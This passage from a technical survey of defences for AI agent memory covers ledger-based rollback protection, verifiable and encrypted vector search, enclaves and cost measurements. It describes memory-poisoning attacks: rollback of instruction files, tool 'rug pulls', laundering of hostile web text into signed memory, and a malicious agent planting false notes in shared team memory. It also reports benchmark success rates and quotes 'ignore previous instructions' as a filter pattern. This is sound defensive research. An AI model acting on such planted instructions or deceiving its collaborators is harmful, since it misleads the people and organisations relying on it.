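The sealed note lets the guard recover from a crash. If the ledger already has the new hash, the guard finishes saving the change, and if not, it discards the note. The numbering limits forks, because when two copies of the agent try to use the same number, only one succeeds and the other stops. But the agent calls its tools before the ledger accepts the new hash, so both copies could still order a printer in that round. Jin and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk after a crash, when a repeated request may repeat an outside action. They recommend handling it in the tool, for example with a unique number for each order.

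A legitimate edit made outside the agent, such as the finance department changing a rules file, looks like tampering, so the user has to approve the exact text before and after the edit.

The researchers prove that the agent acts only on the latest genuine state. The proof assumes that the enclaves and the ledger work as intended, that the user is honest, and that no content reaches the model without passing through the guard. They found the last condition hard to meet in practice. They built the system into DeepSeek Harness, DeepSeek's open-source agent software, and had to search its code for every path to the model. The software sometimes did other work between a check and sending the request. In four tests, a tool changed during that gap reached the model every time. Adding another check at the point of sending stopped this.

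### One rollback against seven systems

Jin and colleagues tested a rollback attack much like the restored spending limit. An older version of an instruction file told the agent to send code to an external review service. The current version barred the agent from sending confidential code to that service and named an internal one. The attacker restored the old file, and the attack succeeded if the agent sent confidential code to the external service.

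They also tested a "rug pull", in which the provider of an approved tool later adds hidden instructions to its description. The table gives the number of successful attacks out of ten:

| System | What it does | Rug pull | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Harness | No added defence | 5 | 10 |
| MemLineage | Signs entries and tracks their origins | 10 | 10 |
| A-MemGuard | Compares lines of reasoning to find suspicious memories | 10 | 7 |
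| Tool pinning | Stores a hash of each approved tool description | 0 | 10 |
| ACE | Checks where a plan would send information | 0 | 10 |
| Tool result parsing | Extracts only the needed data from tool results | 8 | 10 |
| ElephantAgent | Compares tools and memory with the ledger | 0 | 0 |

Tool pinning failed against the rollback because the attacker restored the old hashes along with the old file. MemLineage failed because the old entries still had valid signatures. None of these defences is presented as checking whether a state is the latest, so the comparison shows a gap in them but does not rank them. The MemLineage test also used a third-party reimplementation because the official code was not available.

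In another 140 trials, the researchers attacked ElephantAgent itself, for example by impersonating the ledger or crashing the guard halfway through an update. None of the attacks succeeded. On five coding tasks, the system completed all 50 trials and added 0.6 to 1.0 seconds to each, or 2 to 7 percent after adjusting for differences in the model's response time.

The agent's protected state in these tests was small. The guard hashes all of it at each step, and the time per step rose from 45 to 97 milliseconds as the state grew from 0.7 to 2.9 megabytes. Without the guard, a step took about 22 milliseconds. A memory database with a million entries would need a different method, such as putting the root of a Merkle tree in the ledger and checking only the entries that the agent reads.

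The agent stops whenever it cannot reach a majority of the ledger's nodes. In the experiment, three of the five nodes ran on one virtual machine and two on another, so losing the first machine would have halted the agent. An operator can also stop the agent by deleting the sealed files. The user must then approve its memory again, and an inattentive user could approve the old limit.

ElephantAgent does not stop false content that the agent saves in the normal way. In ten trials, a tool result contained a hidden instruction, and the ledger recorded the resulting state as genuine. The same happened when the attacker altered a working file outside the protected state and the agent later read it. The recorded history makes such content easier to remove. GPT-6 Astra used this history to identify the step responsible in every trial, with no false alarms in ten clean sessions, and the user could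 return to the state before that step. Rolling back also discards every legitimate change made since.

### Genuine entries, but not the relevant one

An operator can mislead the agent by withholding entries, without changing the store. When an employee asks for a printer, the database might return five genuine, current entries about paper, toner and office furniture, each with a valid inclusion proof, but leave out the spending limit. The proofs show that the returned entries are in the store, but not whether the database left out a relevant one.

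To show that the five results are the right ones, the database would have to prove that

similarity(q, i) ≥ similarity(q, j)

for the request q, every returned entry i and every entry j that it did not return. The agent's software could check this by downloading all the embeddings. If each has 3,072 numbers of four bytes, a million of them take up about 12 gigabytes.

A database of map locations can group points into regions and prove that a whole region is too far away to contain a nearer point. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Authenticated Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Outsourced Vector Databases* that such geometric proofs are impractical for embeddings because they have so many dimensions.

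Large databases don't usually find the exact best matches. Many use the HNSW method, which links each embedding to some of its near neighbours. The search starts at a fixed entry, follows links towards entries more similar to the request, and stops when it no longer finds better ones. Because it looks at only a small part of the store, it may miss the best match. Its recall is the share of the true best matches that it finds.

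The database can therefore prove only that it followed the agreed search procedure on the agreed index (the set of entries and the links between them), not that it returned the most similar entries. In *Atlas*, Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues (2026) point out that HNSW, unlike a shortest-path search, has no short certificate of a correct result. Each step depends on the similarities found so far, so a proof has to cover the whole search.

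### Proving that a search ran correctly

The simplest proof lets the agent's software repeat the search. The company builds the index and signs the root of a Merkle tree over it. The database then sends every embedding it compared with the request, along with each embedding's links and the Merkle hashes. The software follows the same links and rejects the answer if it needs an entry that the database did not send or if it gets a different result. In an example by Zhou and colleagues, the search examines seven of 12 entries, and the proof needs only four extra hashes.

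This works, but the embeddings make the proof large. For a collection of about a million texts with 3,072-number embeddings, one proof was 77.61 megabytes, and raw embeddings made up 93.1 percent of it.

Zhou and colleagues' own system, VIDA, leaves the embeddings out. For an embedding x and a request q, the squared distance is

‖x − q‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖q‖² − 2(x · q),

so the software needs only the length of x and the product x · q. The index contains each length and a commitment, a short value that fixes the embedding without containing it. The database sends the products and one proof that they are all correct. To make this proof, it multiplies the products by powers of a random number r and adds them up. The total must equal the product of q and the embeddings combined with the same weights:

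Σ rⁱ(xᵢ · q) = (Σ rⁱxᵢ) · q.

The database obtains r by hashing its claims, so it cannot choose false products to suit r. One false product would almost certainly make the two sides differ.

Over a simulated 4G connection, a verified search of the million texts took 0.63 seconds with VIDA and 16.7 seconds with an earlier system that sends raw embeddings. In most of the experiments, the search returned 100 entries. An agent that needs only five would not necessarily get a proportionally smaller proof, because a search with high recall may examine many entries even when it returns few.

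Atlas is for a provider that wants to keep its index secret. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which requires the computation to have a fixed size. Avramov and colleagues therefore set a maximum number of search steps, which reduces recall somewhat. On a standard set of a million embeddings, Atlas made a 16.5-kilobyte proof in 0.8 seconds, and the client checked it in 40 milliseconds. Making a proof for 100 million embeddings took 2.0 seconds.

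Who builds the index matters more for an agent's memory. In Atlas, the provider builds it, and Avramov and colleagues say that whether the index is well formed is a separate question. A provider could build an index in which no link leads to the spending limit, so the search would never find the limit and the proof would still be valid. With VIDA, the company builds the index, which prevents this. The company must also know the current root, or the database can search last month's index and prove that it did so correctly.

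Even if nobody has tampered with the index, the search can miss the spending limit. Avramov and colleagues report that Atlas, with settings they consider practical, found the closest entry in more than 90 percent of searches on every dataset. That may be good enough for background information, but not for a rule the agent must always follow. The software could instead look up "spending limit" by name in a sorted Merkle tree before every purchase, and refuse to order anything without a valid proof.

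A company could also avoid trusting the database's search. Avramov and colleagues mention Compass, a system in which the client maintains the index and rents only the storage. This design suits an agent's memory better than one built for public search services, because the company already owns the data.

### Checking after the agent has acted

Some systems check the memory only afterwards, which takes less computation or works when no trusted record survives. *V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a database that returns results at once and proves a search correct only if the user challenges it. The database sorts entries into clusters and searches the ones closest to the query. A company could challenge a random sample of searches, or every search that preceded a large purchase. The threat of a challenge may deter a commercial provider, but it does not stop the first false answer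 from reaching the model.

*MEMMARK* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) addresses a worse situation, in which the logs are lost or the attacker controls them and an investigator has only a copy of the memory. The method hides a mark in the agent's choices about how to store facts. An agent can often store a fact in several equally good ways, such as "likes oat milk" or "prefers oat milk", or attach it to one of several related notes. The model lists possible versions with a probability for each, and MemMark uses a secret key to choose among them without changing the probabilities.

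An investigator with the key can repeat these choices and see whether the memory matches. MemMark also hashes each decision, builds a Merkle tree for each session and signs the tree's root. It stores the details needed for checking with the memory entries.

Zhang and colleagues recovered all 40 bits of the hidden mark from an unaltered copy. The average score of the agent's answers on a question-answering test fell only slightly, from 0.2816 to 0.2804. The tests covered ten long conversations and two memory systems.

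When the researchers deleted entries, they could still recover the whole mark from the remaining ones, and the check reported missing leaves in the tree. When they edited entries, the check reported a failed commitment. Heavier editing also damaged the mark. At the highest strength tested, average recovery after content edits fell to 47 percent, and in one case the correct key did no better than a wrong one.

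A missing leaf does not show who removed the entry or why, because memory systems also delete and merge entries during normal maintenance. A complete rollback would be harder for MemMark to detect. A copy of the memory from last month contains matching evidence from last month, so an investigator would need a separate record showing that later sessions took place.

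## What encrypted and verified memory costs

Signing an agent's memory entries adds less than a millisecond to a typical request. Searching the same memory in encrypted form takes seconds, and running the model itself on encrypted text would probably take minutes per word. Figures like these are hard to compare because some leave out the time spent on the network, encrypting the database or generating the model's answer.

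### Tags, signatures and hash trees

The MAC in *SMSR* takes 32 bytes per entry, and computing it for a short text requires only a handful of hash steps. A digital signature takes more work because it relies on public-key arithmetic. *MemLineage* (2026), which describes a defence that signs memory entries and tracks their origins, reports times measured on one otherwise idle processor core. Checking a signature of the common Ed25519 type took 81 microseconds (0.081 milliseconds), and the full check of an entry, including its place in a Merkle tree, took 82. The whole filter took 718 microseconds for eight retrieved entries. The paper estimates that a typical call to a commercial model takes 100 to 1,000 milliseconds, so the filter adds less than one percent even to the fastest of these calls.

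Verification time depends mostly on how many entries the software checks. Checking the whole store before each search, as SMSR does, would take 81 seconds on one core with a million signed entries. A MAC would be much faster, but checking a million entries to use five is still wasteful. If the software searches first and then checks the results until it has enough valid entries, an outsider who adds a thousand false entries about spending limits delays it by only about 81 milliseconds.

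Producing a Merkle tree proof takes little computation if the software stores the inner hashes, because it then only has to look up the few that the proof needs. In MemLineage, producing a proof for a log of 16 entries took 16.4 microseconds. At the same time per entry, software that rebuilt the tree for every proof would need about a second per proof for a log of a million entries, so a test on a small log doesn't show how well an implementation will scale.

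Checking that memory is fresh takes longer than checking signatures. ElephantAgent's checks against an outside ledger added as much as a second to each coding task. That is roughly a thousand times as long as the signature filter takes, though a task includes several steps.

### How much space an encrypted embedding takes

Homomorphic encryption (HE) makes stored data much larger. CKKS, the scheme for approximate numbers that most encrypted searches use, encodes a list of numbers as a polynomial and encrypts it as two polynomials with very large coefficients. A number called the modulus limits how large the coefficients can get. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (Narasimhan, 2026) describes the modulus as a chain of primes whose length the developer fixes in advance. Each successive multiplication uses up one of these primes, so a longer computation needs a larger modulus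 and therefore larger ciphertexts.

Comparing embeddings takes few multiplications, so a small modulus is enough. Suppose each polynomial has 8,192 coefficients and the modulus has 160 bits:

1. The ciphertext takes 2 · 8,192 · 160 / 8 = 327,680 bytes.
2. It has one slot for every two coefficients, so it can hold 4,096 numbers.
3. Five embeddings of 768 numbers each fill 3,840 slots. The remaining 256 stay empty because a sixth embedding does not fit.
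4. Each embedding therefore takes 327,680 / 5 = 65,536 bytes.

Without encryption, the same embedding takes 768 · 4 = 3,072 bytes.

| Form of one embedding | Bytes | Compared with plain form |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3,072 | 1 |
| Encrypted with AES-GCM, including nonce and tag | 3,100 | 1.01 |
| Plain, with a 32-byte MAC | 3,104 | 1.01 |
| Plain, with a 64-byte Ed25519 signature | 3,136 | 1.02 |
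| Encrypted with CKKS | 65,536 | 21.3 |

Homomorphic encryption (HE) increases the size of the embeddings for a million entries from about 3 gigabytes to 66. A company can afford that much disk space, but the database also has to read and process the larger data. HE alone does not stop forged writes, so the company also needs tags. One 32-byte tag per ciphertext adds only 0.01 percent to the ciphertext's size.

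Real files are often larger than this calculation suggests. *Billion-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search under Fully Homomorphic Encryption on a Single GPU* (Isozaki, Bratina and Kim, 2026) allows eight bytes per coefficient for each prime in the chain, then multiplies the total by about 2.5 for file-format overhead. The paper shortens each embedding from 512 numbers to 256 before encrypting it, but the encrypted version still takes about 102,000 bytes, roughly fifty times the 2,048 bytes of the unencrypted original. The paper's collection of 1.39 billion embeddings would grow from about 2.8 terabytes to 142.

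### Searching 100,000 encrypted texts

*PRAG* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) implements a search in which both the stored data and the queries are encrypted with CKKS. Only a trusted client holds the secret key.

The main difficulty is ranking. CKKS can add and multiply but cannot directly determine which of two encrypted scores is higher. PRAG searches an HNSW index, so it has to keep choosing which link to follow. PRAG offers two ways to do this:

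- In the first version, the server replaces the comparison with a polynomial, which needs only additions and multiplications. The polynomial gives each candidate a weight, and the more similar candidates get larger weights.
- In the second version, the server sends the encrypted scores to the client at each stage. The client decrypts them, picks the best candidates and tells the server where to continue.

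Li and colleagues tested both versions on 100,000 samples from a question-answering dataset, using a server with eight virtual processors. The first version took 1.29 seconds per query and found 72.45 percent of the entries it should have found. The second took 7.91 seconds and found 74.45 percent. It also sent about 79 megabytes per query between client and server, compared with 4 megabytes for the first.

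Both versions therefore missed about a quarter of the right entries, which could easily include a spending limit. Encryption probably explains little of this. According to Li and colleagues, the second version is nearly as accurate as an unencrypted search. Avoiding the extra messages therefore lowers accuracy by about two percentage points, and most of the loss must have another cause, such as the index settings.

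The speed figures need independent confirmation. Li and colleagues estimate that building the index takes 10 million to 100 million encrypted comparisons of embeddings, yet the first version built it in 398 seconds. With eight processors, that leaves at most 0.3 milliseconds of processor time per comparison. That would be very fast for CKKS encryption on ordinary processors, unless the software handles many embeddings in each operation.

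Each request also involves work that the query time doesn't include. The client uses a language model to split the request into several more specific queries, which adds at least one model call. The prototype gets its embeddings from OpenAI's embedding model, and any outside service that computes embeddings has to read the text. A company that wants to keep its memory secret would have to run the embedding model itself.

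PRAG's server cannot read the entries, but it can detect which ones each search visits. After enough searches, these visits reveal which entries are linked and therefore similar. In a simulation with 10,000 queries, an attacker recovered 34.7 percent of the links. Li and colleagues reduced this to 1.1 percent by adding dummy searches and rebuilding the encrypted index after every 1,000 queries. They report that searches then took 1.28 times as long. That figure appears to leave out the rebuilding, which at 398 seconds per 1,000 queries would add 0.4 seconds per query.

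PRAG's security proof assumes that the server follows the protocol and only tries to learn from what it sees. The proof does not cover a server that replaces an encrypted entry.

### Searching a billion embeddings

Isozaki and colleagues wanted to search a far larger collection with a single graphics processor (GPU), an Nvidia L40S. They estimate that comparing an encrypted query with all 1.39 billion image embeddings would take about 1,100 GPUs. Their system looks at fewer than 110,000 embeddings per query instead:

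1. The client sends the encrypted query, and the server compares it with the centres of about 1,000 large groups.
2. The client decrypts the scores and chooses the best 16 groups.
3. The server compares the query with the centres of about 18,000 smaller clusters in those groups.
4. The client decrypts these scores and chooses 32 or 64 clusters.
5. The server compares the query with every embedding in the chosen clusters, up to about 90,000 of them, and the client decrypts the scores to find the ten best.

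With 64 clusters and embeddings shortened to 256 numbers, a query took 6.1 seconds, and the correct image was among the ten results 90 percent of the time. A lighter setting took 1.8 seconds and reached 78 percent. On another collection of a billion embeddings, with 96 numbers each, the system reached 90 percent in 2.3 seconds.

These figures exclude network time and the client's decryption. The design keeps both the query and the database encrypted, but in the tests the server stored the database unencrypted, and the software encrypted the rows it needed for each query. The 6.1 seconds cover only loading and comparing already encrypted rows, as in the planned deployment. With encryption included, a query takes about 3.5 times as long.

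The test machine's disk, at about 8 terabytes, could not have held the full 142-terabyte encrypted database. A full deployment may also be slower than the tests suggest. Loading 90,000 rows of 102,000 bytes each, or about 9 gigabytes, would take about nine seconds at the disk's speed of about 1 gigabyte per second.

The system reveals a lot through its access pattern, because the client tells the server which clusters to open. From 10,000 queries, Isozaki and colleagues could recover 72 percent of the true nearest neighbours of each large group, and could identify almost perfectly which small clusters belonged to the same group. The access pattern also reveals to the server which queries are similar. If an agent requests the same memory cluster before every purchase, the storage operator could guess that the cluster contains the spending limit, and would then know which entries to delete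 or replace.

Hiding the real choice among random extra clusters works only once. If an employee repeats a request, the real clusters appear both times and most of the random ones don't, so the server can identify the real ones. Isozaki and colleagues instead assign every cluster to a fixed group and always open the whole group. This reduced the recovery of neighbours from 72 percent to about 2 percent. The server still learns which group the client requested, and it has to load and compare more data for each query.

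### Running the model on encrypted text

In both systems, the client decrypts the results before a language model reads the text. A company would have to run the model under homomorphic encryption (HE) to hide the text at this stage too.

*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Themis, a system that does this for Llama 3 8B, a small open model. Themis runs all 32 layers on one Nvidia H100 GPU, with an input of 128 tokens. That is roughly 100 words, which is enough for the spending limit and the request for a printer, but not for a typical agent's context, which also contains standing instructions, tool descriptions and several other memory entries.

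The encryption settings in *Cachemir* (2026), which covers the same model, help explain why this is so demanding. Each polynomial has 65,536 coefficients and the modulus has 1,763 bits, so a ciphertext at full size takes

2 · 65,536 · 1,763 / 8 ≈ 28.9 million bytes

and holds 32,768 numbers. Llama 3 8B represents each token between layers as 4,096 numbers. For 128 tokens, that makes 524,288 numbers, which fill 16 ciphertexts and take about 462 megabytes. In the 16-bit form that models commonly use, they take about 1 megabyte. Each encrypted number takes about 880 bytes, eleven times as many as in the CKKS storage example above.

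The modulus has to be this large because a model performs long sequences of multiplications. Even 1,763 bits are not enough for 32 layers, so the software regularly has to refresh the ciphertexts, an operation called bootstrapping. With Cachemir's settings, bootstrapping uses 15 successive multiplications and leaves 13 for the model's calculations. Steps that require more than addition and multiplication, such as turning attention scores into weights, also need polynomial approximations.

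Cachemir saves some computation by keeping an encrypted version of the model's key-value cache. This cache stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, so the model does not have to reprocess the whole text for each new token.

The GPU search gives a rough estimate of how long a language model would take to run on encrypted data. In one test, Isozaki and colleagues compared an encrypted query with 16,384 encrypted embeddings of 512 numbers each in 0.323 seconds, which is about 8.4 million multiplications. Llama 3 8B needs about 8 billion to produce one token, which would take about five minutes at the same rate. The real figure could differ a lot in either direction. The model's weights need not be encrypted, which makes each multiplication faster, but the ciphertexts are much larger and bootstrapping takes extra time. Even at one minute per token, a 100-token reply would take an agent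 more than an hour and a half.

Better hardware could reduce this overhead. *TurboFHE* (2026) presents a way to spread encrypted inference over several GPUs. Other researchers have designed processors for HE, such as F1 and Poseidon, or proposed changes to GPUs, such as GME. How much these help depends partly on how quickly data can reach the processor, so *The Future of Fully Homomorphic Encryption System* (2025) examines HE from the storage side. Isozaki and colleagues found that most of the time in the inner loop of their search went on managing GPU memory, not on arithmetic, so a processor that only did arithmetic faster would have helped much less than their software changes did. Those changes alone, such as reading the database with many threads and keeping encrypted rows in the server's main memory, cut the time for one query from 16.7 to 3.1 seconds.

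### Opal keeps the text in enclaves

Kaviani, Ozdarendeli and colleagues (2026) designed *Opal* for personal assistants that remember years of emails, messages and meetings. It keeps the memory encrypted on disk and decrypts entries only inside enclaves. The models run at close to normal speed because they work on readable text inside the enclaves.

Ordinary encryption hides the contents of the entries, but the disk's operator could still see which ones the enclave fetches. Opal hides this with oblivious RAM (ORAM), a way of storing data that makes every access look alike. The encrypted blocks sit in a tree, and the enclave keeps a private record of a random path for each block. To read a block, it fetches a fixed number of blocks along that path, most of which it does not need. Then it assigns the block a new random path. If the agent looks up the spending limit twice in a row, the operator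 sees two unrelated random paths.

ORAM works only if every query makes the same number of accesses. Many memory systems follow links from one entry to the next and make a different number of accesses each time. Opal avoids this by keeping a compact index inside the enclave. The index records people, dates, projects and types of document, along with shortened versions of the embeddings. A query goes as follows:

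1. A language model in an enclave works out the conditions in the request, such as "from Alice" or "last Monday".
2. The index narrows the search to entries that meet these conditions.
3. An embedding model in another enclave computes the request's embedding, and the software compares it with the shortened ones.
4. The software fetches the full embeddings of the 200 best candidates from the disk and compares them again.
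5. It fetches the texts of the ten best, and the language model writes the answer.

Opal fetches 200 embeddings and ten texts for every query. Maintenance could also reveal information, for example if the software deleted old entries right after a busy day. Opal therefore performs maintenance only on blocks that normal accesses have already brought into the enclave.

Kaviani and colleagues tested Opal on a year of artificial personal data, with 257,000 pieces of text and 51,000 summaries. A query took 2.32 seconds, compared with 1.48 seconds for the same system without encryption or ORAM. Model calls accounted for 1.15 seconds of the protected query's time. Saving an entry took 0.94 seconds, about twice as long as without protection. The test ran over the network between a client in Iowa and enclaves on the US East Coast.

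| System | Entries | Main hardware | Time per write | Time per query | What the query time covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAG, server ranks | 100,000 | 8 virtual processors | 7.3 ms | 1.29 s | Search |
| PRAG, client ranks | 100,000 | 8 virtual processors | 5.4 ms | 7.91 s | Search |
| Isozaki and colleagues | 1.39 billion | 1 L40S GPU | Encrypted in advance | 6.1 s | Search without the network |
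| Opal | 308,000 | 4 virtual processors, plus B200 GPUs for the models | 0.94 s | 2.32 s | Search, network and the model's answer |

Opal's write times are longer than PRAG's, but they also include computing the embedding and the trip across the network. Opal does more in each query than either PRAG version, yet takes less time than the more accurate one.

Hiding the access pattern also costs less than one might expect. The simple alternative is to load the whole encrypted memory into the enclave for every query. With 524,000 entries, that means reading 4.55 gigabytes, while Opal reads 1.7 megabytes. ORAM's tree takes about three times as much disk space, but disk space is cheap. Kaviani and colleagues estimate that processors and storage for a million users would cost 1.40 million dollars a year with Opal and 21.13 million with the simple alternative. Calls to the models add about 3.8 million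 dollars in both cases. The estimates use list prices and artificial usage data, but according to the paper, a major AI provider is considering Opal for millions of users.

The protection didn't make the answers worse. Opal found the information needed for a correct answer in 60.5 percent of cases, compared with 56.9 percent for Graphiti, an unprotected memory system. The low rates reflect how hard the questions were, but they also show that such systems are far from reliably finding a rule that matters.

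Opal can detect tampering and rollback, which PRAG cannot. Each ORAM store has a Merkle tree, and a MAC covers the roots of both trees and a counter that only the user's device can advance. An altered or outdated store fails this check on the next request. This protection has a gap after a crash, because the enclave may have to restart from its last saved state and can lose later updates. If the finance department lowered the limit just before a crash, the old limit could return.

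Opal also has room for only about a year of data. It deletes entries that no query has used for long enough and keeps only summaries of past activity. This suits personal messages, but a company should store something like a spending limit separately, because the agent may need it even after a year without purchases.

The low overhead depends on trusting the hardware. Kaviani and colleagues assume that nobody can read or alter what happens inside an enclave, and their security proof excludes attacks on the processor itself. Homomorphic encryption keeps the data secret from the server without this assumption.

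### What defences cost when nobody is attacking

Defences that go beyond hashes and signatures often call a language model. SMSR, for example, makes ten calls per request for its random selections. These defences can also reject genuine entries.

Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured both costs in conversations without any attack. He used five long dialogues from a standard test set and 255 questions about them, and ran each defence three times. The same model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, extracted the memories, answered the questions and ran those defences that needed a model. The extra tokens are relative to everything the unprotected agent used:

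| Defence | What it does | Extra tokens | What it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | Blocks messages with phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" | 0% | Nothing |
| Provenance check | Blocks messages that do not come from the user | 0% | Nothing |
| Anomaly detection | Asks the model whether each new message is suspicious | 1.5% | 0.4% of messages |
| Reranker | Asks the model whether to trust each retrieved memory | 3.0% | 2.2% of retrieved memories |
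| All four | Combines the defences above | 4.5% | 0.4% of messages and 1.3% of retrieved memories |

No defence measurably reduced the share of correct answers. With the reranker, the measured share rose by 0.6 points (95 percent confidence interval −2.6 to +3.8), so a loss of one or two points could have gone undetected.

An earlier version of the study reported that the reranker lowered the score by 4.4 points. Bhowmik later found that he had used a different model for the reranker and its answers than for the baseline. Changing the model without any defence lowered the score by 2.9 points, and the remaining 1.5 could have been chance. The same mistake is easy to make in any test that adds a defence and changes the model at the same time.

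Accuracy was unchanged even though the reranker dropped relevant memories, which is a problem for rules like the spending limit. It dropped at least one memory in 14.9 percent of questions. An outside annotator examined 50 of the dropped memories, and according to the final labels, the content justified dropping only two. Of the other 48, 26 were relevant to the question, but only three of these drops turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The agent could usually manage without the missing memory, perhaps because others contained the same information. It would have no such substitute if the spending limit were stated in only one entry and the reranker dropped it.

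The reranker added only three percent more tokens because the agent used many tokens to extract memories from 750 messages and answered only 255 questions. The reranker makes ten extra model calls per question, one for each retrieved memory, so an agent that reads its memory more often than it writes to it would have a larger percentage increase. That agent would also have to wait for the calls unless the software ran them in parallel.

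The provenance check is the closest to the purpose of signatures, but the test shows little about how it affects usefulness. The messages had no recorded source, so the software treated them all as the user's and the check had nothing to block. At a real company, an agent learns a lot from documents and tools, and a rule that accepts only the user's own words would reject a spending limit the agent read in a finance department PDF.

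Bhowmik suspects that the reranker makes so many mistakes because it is given a short memory without the question or the message the memory came from. He suggests including both, though he has not tested this and it would use more tokens. The software can include the original message only if it has kept it, so storing the finance director's signed message beside the agent's summary would help here too.

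## False content that carries a valid signature

A valid signature shows who approved a memory entry, but not whether the entry is true or where its content came from. This matters most when an agent writes its own memory, because the software then signs whatever the model took from the last web page, email or PDF it read.

### From a hostile page to a signed entry

Suppose an employee asks the purchasing agent to compare printer suppliers. One supplier's web page includes the sentence "Under the group agreement, orders up to 50,000 euros need no further approval", but no such agreement exists. At the end of the session, the model writes in its summary that "Printer orders up to 50,000 euros need no further approval (group agreement)." The memory service signs this entry with the agent's key.

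Two weeks later, another employee orders a printer for 7,000 euros, and the search returns the entry. The signature is valid, the entry is in the Merkle tree, and the root is the latest one. All three results are correct, since the agent wrote the sentence and nobody has changed it. The model places the order without asking the finance director.

The supplier needed no key and no access to the database. The summary removed clues that might have made a reader suspicious, such as the page's address and the sales talk around the sentence, so the entry looks like one of the agent's own notes. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, calls this laundering. In his example, a page tells an agent to send the customer list to a certain address whenever backups come up. The agent notes this in its own words, and weeks later, when asked about backups, it sends the list.

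A rule that accepts spending limits only from the finance department's key would stop the false entry. But a company can write such a rule only if it knows in advance who should supply a fact, and it doesn't know that for most of what an agent remembers.

### How often agents save planted text and act on it

In the benchmark by Dash and colleagues, the attacker cannot access the database and can only put text where the agent will read it. A signing service would therefore have signed every false entry that the agents saved. The benchmark has 3,240 cases in seven areas, including email, calendars and web browsing. In each case, the agent does an ordinary task that involves the attacker's text. Another language model then checks whether the attacker's instruction has reached the agent's memory, and a related request in a new session tests whether the instruction changes what the agent does.

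The table covers all six kinds of attack. Each overall figure is the share of attempts that the agent saved multiplied by the share of saved entries that affected the later session.

| What the attacker's text does | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: overall | HERMES: saved | HERMES: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the agent to remember something | 18.3% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 36.8% |
| Tells it to do so once the user gives a common reply, such as "yes" | 67.9% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 70.5% |
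| Repeats a claim so that it ends up in the session's summary | 45.1% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 59.5% |
| States a plausible false fact | 8.3% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 27.2% |
| Describes a past success that never happened | 31.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| Gets a harmful step into a reusable procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 36.0% |

The third attack directly exploits summarising. When a model condenses a long session, it treats repeated text as important, even if the same outsider wrote every copy. HERMES condenses its memory at 2,200 characters, so an attacker can trigger this step by making the text longer.

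Filters that look for malicious instructions caught obvious attacks more often than plausible ones. PromptArmor, the best of the four filters that Dash and colleagues tested, detected 84 percent of attacks that used commands or repetition but only 42.5 percent of the rest. Retraining or adapting the filters for memory poisoning hardly helped.

Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. For email, Slack and web browsing, the researchers gave the agent the attacker's text in a block labelled as untrusted data instead of having the agent fetch it, so success rates in real use could differ.

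### An insider whose team vouches for the falsehood

When several agents share a memory, a false claim can gain credibility from the record that contains it. Ahn and Chang (2026) tested this in *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* with teams of three agents that discuss each question for two rounds. In the simpler of two memory designs, the system saves a discussion if the team reaches the correct answer. Before each new question, it shows the team the three most similar saved discussions.

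One of the three agents works for the attacker. It helps the team answer the current question correctly, but adds a note about a target question that will come up later. In the note, it describes the target question, gives a false "correction" to what people believe about it, and says the correction applies nowhere else. The team therefore still gets the current question right, and the system stores the discussion, including the note, as a success. The attacker may do this in up to three of the ten tasks before the target question. When the target question comes up, the malicious agent points to the note and urges the others to apply it.

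The table shows the share of questions on which the team switched from the correct answer to the attacker's. All agents ran on gpt-5.4-nano and were given 100 questions from each of three standard tests. G-Memory is an existing system that reorganises past discussions before reusing them.

| Memory and test | Full attack | Planted note, but attacker absent later | Same claim made directly, no planted note |
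|---|---|---|---|
| Simple memory, MMLU-Pro (reasoning) | 32.5% | 22.9% | 3.6% |
| Simple memory, TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 79.5% | 60.2% | 18.1% |
| Simple memory, MedMCQA (medicine) | 79.1% | 49.3% | 11.9% |
| G-Memory, MMLU-Pro | 22.2% | 9.9% | 2.5% |
| G-Memory, TruthfulQA | 34.2% | 13.9% | 25.3% |
| G-Memory, MedMCQA | 39.5% | 18.4% | 10.5% |

In the simple memory, the planted note alone misled the team far more often than the same claim made openly in the discussion. Ahn and Chang attribute this to the note's apparent source, the team's own successful experience. The pattern was less consistent in G-Memory. On TruthfulQA, the direct claim misled the team more often than the note alone did, partly because G-Memory retrieved the planted records less often.

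The attack was least effective on MMLU-Pro, where agents can often work out the answer themselves. They cannot deduce a company's spending limit, so planting a false limit is probably more like attacking the medical questions. But the experiment favoured the attacker, who knew the order of the tasks and which question to target. Adding an agent to audit the discussion only partly reduced the attack's success.

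If each agent signed its own contributions, the malicious agent's note would carry that agent's valid signature. This could help if the software showed the author's name whenever it retrieved the note, because the claim would again look like one agent's opinion. If the memory service instead put a single signature on the whole discussion, it would certify the note along with the correct answer.

### Recording which entries influenced which

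The software can also sign a record of where an entry came from. In *MemLineage*, each signed entry contains its text, its writer, a hash of the original source, a trust level and a list of "parents", the earlier entries in the model's context when it wrote this one. Each parent is weighted from 0 to 1 by how strongly it influenced the new text. Because the signature covers the trust level and the parents, an outsider cannot relabel a web page as trusted.

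The software then adds the entry to a log modelled on the public logs that record website certificates. The log is a Merkle tree that only grows. To delete an entry, the software adds a deletion marker and keeps the original hash, so the deletion leaves evidence.

Trust levels run from 0 for the user's own words to 3 for outside content such as web pages. A new entry c gets its level from its parents p by the rule

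trust(c) = max over p of 1[w(p, c) > τ] · trust(p).

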